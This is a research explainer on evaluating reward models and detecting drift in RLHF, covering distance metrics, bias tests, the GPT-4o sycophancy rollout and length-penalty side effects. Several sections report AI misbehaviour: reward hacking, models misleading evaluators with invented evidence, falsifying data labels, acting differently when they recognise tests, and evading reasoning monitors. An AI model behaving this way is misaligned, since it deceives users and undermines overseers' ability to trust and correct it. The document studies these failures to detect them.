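Training on the compressed gold scores raised true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model even did better than the unchanged gold scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial sixth reward model, so it does not mean accuracy is generally harmful.

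Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the learned reward models, true reward stopped rising sooner and could start to fall. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models is right for all of them.

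The table also shows that accuracy on the audit distribution can be misleading. The reward model trained without any of the policy's outputs was the most accurate of the five on the dataset's answers and the least accurate on the outputs it would have to score. Measuring reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own outputs requires only samples from the policy and labels for some of them. But these measurements describe the policy before training, so they go out of date as the policy changes.

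### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to calculate how far apart two whole reward functions are. A useful distance has to ignore differences that cannot affect what a policy should do. Subtracting the functions' scores doesn't work, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Doubling every reward changes the scores a lot without changing which policies are better, and a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

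Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores the scale of the rewards, any constant added to them, and potential shaping, which adds this amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ gives each state a number, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For instance, a maze designer could reward a robot for each step towards the exit and penalize it for each step away. Over a whole route, these rewards and penalties add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so the best route stays the same.

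The calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a version from which shaping has been removed:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the average by 1, so the change cancels. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

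EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For a chat model that gives one response to each prompt, shaping can only add the same amount to the score of every answer to that prompt. The calculation then reduces to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating what remains. In the ten-answer example, if the true rewards and both models' scores are evenly spaced, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.29 for reward model A and 0.52 for B, even though the two models are equally accurate.

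Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward function. The loss is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy makes any transition more common than it was in the test. This guarantee is often too weak to use. If all rewards are 1 or −1, γ is 0.9 and K is 10, the limit is 1,600 times the distance, but two policies' total rewards can never differ by more than 20. The guarantee is therefore informative only for distances below 0.0125, which require a correlation above about 0.9997.

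The EPIC distance can be small even when a reward model makes a large error on a rare output. If true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model's only error is to give a score of 10 to a worthless answer that appears once in a million outputs, the distance is only 0.017. The guarantee still doesn't rule out a policy that always gives that answer, because K would be a million.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that the EPIC distance between reward functions that differ only in this way can come arbitrarily close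 to its maximum of 1. This limitation of EPIC matters for agents whose actions have uncertain results, but not for a chat model that gives a single response.

To compute a STARC distance, researchers remove shaping and similar differences, divide each reward function by its size and measure how far apart the results are. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the worst-case loss. They also prove that if the distance is large, some change of policy would look like an improvement under one reward function but be a substantial loss under the other. A large EPIC distance does not guarantee this.

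STARC requires knowledge of how actions change the environment. EPIC does not, but as a result it averages over transitions that may be impossible in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this because a learned reward model's scores for such transitions are unreliable.

Both distances also need a second reward function to compare with, and the true one is almost never available. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and looking for clusters, because independent methods that reach similar results are more likely to be right. But reward models that inherited the same bias from their labellers or pretraining would also form a cluster.

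### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers use paired tests to check for a specific bias. They change one feature of an answer, such as its length, and keep everything else the same, so any change in the score is due to that feature. If adding a compliment raises the score of an otherwise identical answer, they can put the size of the increase into the reweighting formula to predict how much more common compliments will become, which they can't predict from overall accuracy.

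*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that does this for style. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,327 test items, each with three right and three wrong answers to the same prompt. Each set of three has a short answer, a detailed one, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and bold text. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer is more elaborate in the three easy pairs, the styles match in the three normal pairs, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three hard pairs.

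A reward model that judged only content would do equally well on all three kinds. One that judged only style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong. These results, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, show how much reward models differ:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
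| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first three are almost equally accurate when the styles match, but their accuracy on hard pairs ranges from 42% to 63%. The first does worse than chance on the hard pairs, although it scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2.

Evaluators can also vary the order in which a model judge sees the answers. *LegalRewardBench* showed each pair to the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 50%. Averaging stops position bias from distorting the accuracy figure. To measure the bias itself, evaluators could count how often the verdict changes with the order.

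Paired tests require changing one feature without affecting others, which is easy for answer order but hard for tone. A language model asked to make an answer more confident may also remove a useful qualification. OpenAI's audit of its personality reward had a related weakness, since outputs with and without creature words could also have differed in playfulness. Paired tests also find only the biases that somebody thought to test, and few people would have thought to test whether a reward model favors mentions of goblins.

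### Checking the highest scores

Training and best-of-N sampling both favour outputs with high scores, so errors in scoring those outputs matter most. One check is calibration, which compares the win rates that the scores predict with people's actual choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one answer scores 2 points higher than another, people should choose it 88% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the real difference is about 0.4 points.

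Even an unbiased reward model tends to overrate the answers it scores highest, because an answer is more likely to score highly if its error is positive. The inflated win rates in *CharacterFlywheel* may be an example.

Ordinary test sets contain too few high-scoring outputs to measure this exaggeration. In a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, only about 20 would involve an output from the top 1% of scores, and a win rate estimated from 20 comparisons has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 400 such comparisons, so researchers must deliberately collect high-scoring outputs and pay people to judge them. Even then, researchers learn little about outputs that score higher than any in the sample.

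Researchers can search for such outputs directly. The simplest method is to score every possible short answer, as Christian and colleagues did with single tokens, but this quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. Researchers can also sample many answers from the policy and inspect the highest-scoring ones. However, picking the best of 10,000 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8.2 from the policy. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than that, so it may reach outputs that sampling misses.

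A more powerful search uses the reward model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to each token's internal representation would affect the score. The search starts with some text, uses the gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, scores the resulting texts, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. This requires access to the reward model's parameters, and someone still has to judge whether the final text is a bad answer or a very good one that deserves its high score.

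Many of the texts found this way are gibberish that a model would almost certainly never sample during training, so a smaller error in a fluent answer is usually a bigger threat. A search that finds no errors does not prove that there are none.

### Reading a reward model's internal features

Researchers can examine how a reward model calculates its scores instead of testing it from outside. The last step is usually a weighted sum. As Liu and colleagues explain, the language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the reward is the sum of each number times its weight. The difference between two answers' scores is therefore exactly the weighted sum of the differences between their numbers.

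The individual numbers inside a reward model rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses these numbers as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a bulleted list. If one answer scores 1.2 points higher than another, researchers might attribute 0.5 points of the difference to a correct calculation, 0.4 to an apology and 0.3 to a list. They can then check the apology's effect by removing that feature and recalculating the score.

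Unlike paired tests, this method can reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for. It also need not make the reward model much less accurate. Llama-SARM-4B, a reward model built around a sparse autoencoder, scored 73.8% in Malik and colleagues' tests, slightly above the larger Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

The breakdown can still mislead. The features never reproduce the original numbers perfectly, and people guess their labels from examples. More seriously, a feature that seems to represent quality may itself depend on length, because earlier layers of the network have combined the two. The final sum would then show a large contribution from quality and none from length, even though longer answers scored higher. Finding this dependence would require tracing the calculation back through the earlier layers or running a paired test on length.

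### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to train a new policy against the reward model and see what it learns. Researchers start from a policy that was not used to build the reward model, save copies during training, and compare the reward model's scores for each copy's outputs with an independent judgement of those outputs. This can reveal errors on outputs that nobody had imagined, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

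In 2023, McKinney and colleagues showed why a learned reward function should be tested by training a new policy. Researchers had usually judged a reward function by the policy trained alongside it, but some that had apparently worked well could not train a new policy from scratch. How severe these failures were depended on the reward model's design and on which behaviour its training data contained. Such a failure can occur when a reward model learns mostly from a competent agent's behaviour and gives poor guidance on the mistakes an untrained agent makes. The original agent had already passed that stage, so its success concealed the error.

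Retraining takes a lot of compute, and its results can be hard to interpret. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward model will look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. A bad reward model can also look good if the test doesn't expose its errors. Suppose users prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy will correctly choose A, and the error will appear only when A is unavailable and the policy chooses C, the worst option. The independent judgement may also share the reward model's biases, which would make the trained policy seem better than it is.

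Researchers are looking for ways to predict the result of training without paying for it. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining policies that have already been trained from the same starting point on other rewards. Their prediction for a new reward is

new policy ∝ reference policy × (policy 1 / reference policy)^α₁ × (policy 2 / reference policy)^α₂ × …

The researchers find the weights α by regression. They score a small set of answers with the new reward model and find the combination of existing policies that best accounts for the scores. For example, if α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0.5, a word that the first policy made three times as likely and the second made twice as likely becomes about 4.2 times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

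The formula is exact when the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every policy has reached its optimum. In experiments, mostly with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, Hamidieh and colleagues recovered most of the gain from real training on such combined rewards, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs. For other rewards, they calculate a coverage score, the share of the variation in the new scores that the existing policies can explain. A low score indicates that the prediction is unreliable and a real training run is needed. But if the sample of answers used for this calculation contains no example of an unusual exploit, coverage could be high even though none of the existing policies had learned the exploit and real training would find it.

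## How is drift noticed during and after training?

Developers notice drift by checking a policy against signals that training does not directly optimize, such as a stronger judge's scores, the policy's earlier outputs or the opinions of people who try it. The reward alone is a poor guide because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting errors in the reward model. The other signals can also miss drift. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, most test results looked good, and the model's sycophancy became clear only after release.

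### Checking the reward against a second judge

One warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent score stalls or falls. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked both scores for models that answer questions about images. In one task, a model with 2 billion parameters had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but its reward checked only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model that played no part in the reward judged the results on a scale from 0 to 10. As the reward rose, the judge's average rating fell to 0.98 points below its rating of the model before reinforcement learning. The judge classed 42.6% of the outputs as reward hacking.

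In a chart-reading task, the reward checked only the format of the answer. The reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought both runs were going well.

Yao and colleagues also investigated whether training had created the failures or just left old ones in place. They compared the rate of hacking among all outputs with the rate among outputs that earned more reward than the earlier version's answers to the same questions. Suppose the judge finds hacking in 40 of 100 outputs, and 50 of the 100 earn more reward than before. If 25 of those 50 are hacks, the rate among them is 50%, compared with 40% overall, so the gains in reward are concentrated on hacks. They found this pattern with several rewards and model sizes, and concluded that training was creating failures. The measure does not quite prove this, since it does not account for whether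 the earlier answer was also a hack.

A second judge will miss drift caused by biases that it shares with the reward model. It can also miss slow changes. Estimating a win rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons, so a small decline between two saved versions is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Comparing each version with the original policy makes gradual drift easier to see.

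### Distance and disagreement

KL divergence from the reference policy measures how much the policy has changed, but not whether the change is good. A sudden jump can alert developers that the policy has started producing a new kind of output. But the average over all prompts can hide a serious change in a few of them. Suppose that on 1% of prompts, the share of answers that endorse something dangerous rises from 0.1% to 50%, and nothing else changes. The average KL divergence is only 0.028. If the policy instead starts every answer with a greeting that it used to include 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 2.3, more than 80 times as large. Developers can partly fix this by calculating KL divergence separately for different kinds of prompt.

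When several reward models disagree about an answer, the policy may have reached outputs their training data did not cover. Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually score familiar answers similarly, but may score strange ones differently. Only differences between a model's scores are meaningful, so developers first have to subtract each model's average score for the prompt. Suppose three models then score an ordinary answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an odd one 3.0, 0.8 and −0.8. Both answers average 1.0, but the wide spread in the second set of scores is a reason to inspect that answer.

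Disagreement among reward models fails as a sign of drift when the models share a bias. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, so a policy could drift towards false confidence without causing much disagreement. False alarms also occur, since reward models may disagree about an unusually good answer simply because it is unfamiliar.

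### Counting features in the outputs

Counting a particular feature in a model's outputs takes little effort, and the result is easy to interpret. Yao and colleagues counted refusals and, separately, refusals of 20 tokens or fewer, which showed whether the policy was converging on a stock phrase. The prompts should stay the same from one count to the next, so that nobody mistakes a change in users' requests for drift.

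Like paired tests, counts cover only the features somebody thought to check. Automatic clustering can find others. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) used it on 81,000 transcripts from AI auditors, models that probe other models for bad behaviour. A small model wrote a one-paragraph summary of the strategy in each transcript, and a program then grouped similar summaries. This produced 14 strategies, and the researchers could track each one's share over training. A method like this can still miss anything the summaries leave out, which could easily include a verbal tic.

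### What made a trait more common?

Researchers can count how often a trait appears and establish that it has spread without learning why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, introduces a formal framework for explaining such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait here is something a model does at a measurable rate, such as flattering users. Teun van der Weij and co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe quantitatively the training pressures that change this rate. They tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to use measurement to settle questions that researchers have mostly debated qualitatively, and to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address those pressures.

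The covariance rule illustrates how to separate pressures. In the business-plan example, training to the optimum at b = 1 should raise the share of endorsements by 5.5 percentage points. If the share rises by 11 points, the reward on these prompts accounts for only half of the increase. The rest must have another source, such as training on other prompts that use the same parameters. Correcting the reward on the flawed-plan prompts would then leave much of the problem in place. OpenAI's creature words similarly became more common even in answers that never received the reward for a nerdy personality.

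*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to calculate when training should favour reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about reward, over behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. This is a hypothesis about real training, which developers could test by tracking reward-seeking while they vary the range of tasks.

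### Which stage of training sets a model's values?

A developer who finds an unwanted trait after reinforcement learning may blame the reward model when an earlier training stage caused it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models throughout both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the preference training that follows.

Researchers asked Llama and Qwen models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with its classifications in 92 of the 100 cases they checked. The researchers averaged these probabilities and measured the drift in a model's values as the change in the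 averages between two points in training.

Fine-tuning changed the models quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability neared its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made neutral answers only slightly more likely but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

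Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-training methods to UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Only proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used a separate reward model. The other two were direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO without a reference policy. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
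|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The researchers call these changes small and conclude that preference training rarely alters the values set by fine-tuning. That conclusion seems too strong for climate change, where SimPO's effect was more than two-thirds as large as the 38-point shift from fine-tuning on immigration. DPO also had more effect than the table suggests, because it made opposition 6 to 10 points more likely.

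They argue convincingly that the effect is generally weaker because the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data usually take similar positions, so comparing them gives little information about which position to reward. When the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference training did change the models' values, and the three methods gave different results. A reward model's political bias may therefore have little effect until the policy starts producing answers that differ politically.

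The classifications measure only what a model writes, so they can't distinguish a balanced view from a habit of declining to take sides. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to write neutral, refusal-style responses.

Research at Google DeepMind also suggests that many of Gemini's safety-related traits come from fine-tuning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two of these traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to the older "teacher" model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

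When a new model inherits a trait from a teacher model, the effects of an old reward error can go unnoticed. If reinforcement learning made the teacher flattering, fine-tuning a new model on the teacher's answers could make it flattering too. Developers who measured only how the new model changed during reinforcement learning would find no drift, because it was already flattering when that stage began.

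### Tracking traits inside the model

Researchers can also look for drift in a model's internal activity. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that starts with a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers record the model's internal numbers, called activations, for one set of answers that shows the trait and another that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

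Suppose the model had only two internal numbers, or activations, averaging (3, 1) in sycophantic answers and (1, 1) in others. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first activation matters. An answer with activations of (2.5, 4) is three-quarters of the way from the ordinary average to the sycophantic one along this vector. If the average answer to a fixed set of prompts moves in this direction during training, the model is probably becoming more sycophantic, even if the wording has barely changed. Subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations can suppress the trait.

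These vectors give researchers a way to influence behaviour associated with a trait, but do not reveal a model's full conception of something as complex as evil, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans. They can also reflect something other than the intended trait. If the sycophantic examples were longer than the others, the vector would partly measure length, and researchers could mistake a drift towards longer answers for sycophancy.

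### Working backwards to the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. For a policy trained to the KL-penalised optimum, the reweighting formula gives the answer directly:

reward = (1/b) × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

In the business-plan example, training at b = 4 raised the share of endorsements from 10% to 45%, which multiplied the odds by 7.4. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0, and dividing by 4 gives a reward advantage of 0.5, which matches the reward model's actual bias. Repeating this calculation for successive versions of the policy would show whether its effective objective was changing.

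Inferring the reward advantage correctly requires knowing how the behaviour arose. If b had been 1, the same change in behaviour would imply a reward advantage of 2.0. If the developers had stopped the run when the share had reached only 23%, the formula with b = 4 would give an advantage of 0.25, half the true bias. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that even slightly wrong assumptions about how a policy responds to rewards can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

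Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried the approach on small language models trained to avoid toxic text. The best reward functions they recovered predicted human preferences more than 80% of the time. But different reward functions could explain the same behaviour, so a good fit does not identify the one a model maximises. The method also cannot show whether the model represents that objective internally or only behaves in ways that match it.

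### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

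Changing the weights of two rewards can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while the click-based reward scores it 0.4 higher. If the weights are 90% and 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall, but at 60% and 40% it scores 0.04 higher.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

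The users' response was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer will probably also prefer the flattering model in a short trial, so the trial and the reward could agree even if both were misleading.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Over the weekend it became clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

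The company then decided to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the measured results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users volunteer to try models early.

### When people can't see the error

Testers' impressions help detect changes that people can easily notice, such as a fawning tone, but are less useful when a wrong answer looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models on programming problems and on questions about long passages, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers increased by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for programming.

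Although nobody had rewarded the models for deceiving people, they had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran.

Evaluators can become less reliable in this way without becoming less careful. Suppose they catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. If three-quarters of the mistakes are obvious, they catch 70% overall. If training replaces obvious mistakes with subtle ones until only a quarter are obvious, they catch 30%. The experiment used old models, so its figures do not describe current systems, but the same selection can occur whenever the reward comes from people's approval. Giving evaluators more time, or answers they can check independently, would reduce the effect.

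### Automated audits and models that recognise tests

Developers increasingly use AI auditors to look for bad behaviour before a release, because an auditor can hold far more conversations than a team of people. But an auditor's own training can go wrong. Rosu and Wang first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, and also tried rewarding it for identifying behaviour they had planted in the target model. In these trials, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

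Comparing two investigations of the same target worked better. The researchers also made half of the targets harmless to discourage false alarms. A small Claude model trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. Its training used planted behaviours, which may be easier to identify than gradual, unintended drift.

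A test before release is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In Apollo Research's tests, summarised in *A Science of Scheming*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and the testers had only three days with it. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". It also misbehaved less than its predecessors while mentioning tests more often.

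### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal drift that isn't visible in the answer. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that the grader will like a compliment, then produce praise that looks sincere. Developers can use another model to search the reasoning for such statements.

Visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of drift. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute finds that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

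A model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when it is long and seems candid. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its situation was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test. A model could also recognise the test but misjudge what would earn reward, and follow a dangerous instruction because it believed graders always favour obedience.

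Developers can make the problem worse by penalising whatever a monitor flags. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that such penalties can favour hacks that the monitor misses, so a monitor that was useful early in training may detect little later. Fewer alerts could then mean that the policy has stopped cheating or that its cheating has become harder to detect. A separate monitor that does not affect the reward can help distinguish the two. Contrastive belief tests, which measure how a model's actions change with its beliefs about the grader, can also help.

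## Can a known bias be removed without creating another?

A known bias can sometimes be removed without creating another, but the corrected reward model's test scores can't show whether this has worked. Correcting a bias changes which outputs score highest, so training may start to favour a different error. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In their example, a length penalty shortened a model's answers but also made the model more overconfident and less accurate. Developers can instead combine several reward models, give less weight to uncertain scores or update the reward model during training. These methods reduce some errors but often miss biases that the reward models share.

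### How the standard fix works

To correct a bias towards length, developers score the answers in the audit distribution and measure features such as length and confidence. They then use regression to estimate how much the score rises with length when the other measured features stay the same, and subtract that effect:

corrected reward = reward − g × length

If g is 0.4 points per 100 words, a 300-word answer loses 1.2 points. Repeating the regression on the same answers now gives a length effect of exactly zero, whether or not the fix was any good, because the developers have subtracted the effect that the regression found.

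The bias can return when the policy's answers differ from the audit answers. Suppose the reward model's bonus for length is 0.1 × (length in hundreds of words)², and the audit answers are spread evenly around 200 words. The regression then gives a g of 0.4. But for answers of around 500 words, the bonus rises by about 1.0 point per 100 words, so the corrected reward still adds about 0.6 points for each extra 100 words.

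The correction can also change other features. Subtracting a reward for length has the same effect as adding a penalty on it, which affects whatever tends to accompany length in the policy's answers. Under the covariance rule, the change in any other feature is approximately

−b × g × Cov(feature, length)

If the policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance is negative and the fix makes the policy more confident.

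### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

The table adapts an example from Lamparth and colleagues. A reward model gives equal weight to quality, length and confidence, although only quality matters. The developers remove the reward for length and train at b = 1. All three features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance formula is exact.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
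|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes are relative to a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues call the outcome "substitution" when another irrelevant feature changes and quality does not improve. This definition is broad because it includes cases where the other feature becomes less common.

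Overcorrection may occur because the developers subtracted too much or because length was a useful sign of quality. To find out which, they can subtract only part of the estimated effect, such as 25%, 50% or 75%. If one of these smaller corrections improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, length probably carried information that the reward model needed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds that earlier length corrections often made reward models less accurate on pairs where the better answer was longer.

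### Why audit scores cannot tell the outcomes apart

Every row of the table could have the same reward model, correction and audit answers, because the rows differ only in the correlations in the starting policy's own answers. Any score calculated from the audit answers, including ranking accuracy and the EPIC and STARC distances, would therefore be the same in every row, even if the developers knew the true reward of every audit answer. Adding audit answers that test for sycophancy or confidence would not help, because they would still not show what the trained policy writes.

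The proof shows that identical scores can precede opposite outcomes, but not how often this happens. Developers can still predict the outcome with the reweighting formula if they know b and the audit answers come from the starting policy. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

Ranking accuracy also does not measure changes in the size of the scores. If a correction halves every difference between scores, training proceeds as if the developers had halved b.

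Developers can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing the policies' quality and other features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, though the proof is simple because the outcomes are defined by these comparisons. In practice, developers still need a good proxy for true reward, and they can rule out substitution only among the features they measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting policy. A short reinforcement learning run or best-of-N sampling can reduce the computation needed.

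### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

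| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error on TriviaQA | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The model's confidence also became less informative about which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% without a penalty to 65% with the penalty of 8.

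The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left accuracy and calibration almost unchanged. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty encouraged the model to stop hedging. Reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges add tokens. With the penalty of 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by another 0.8 points.

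This explanation is plausible but unproven. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence had grown or whether the model refused more questions. The results could therefore reflect overcorrection with a small side effect. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

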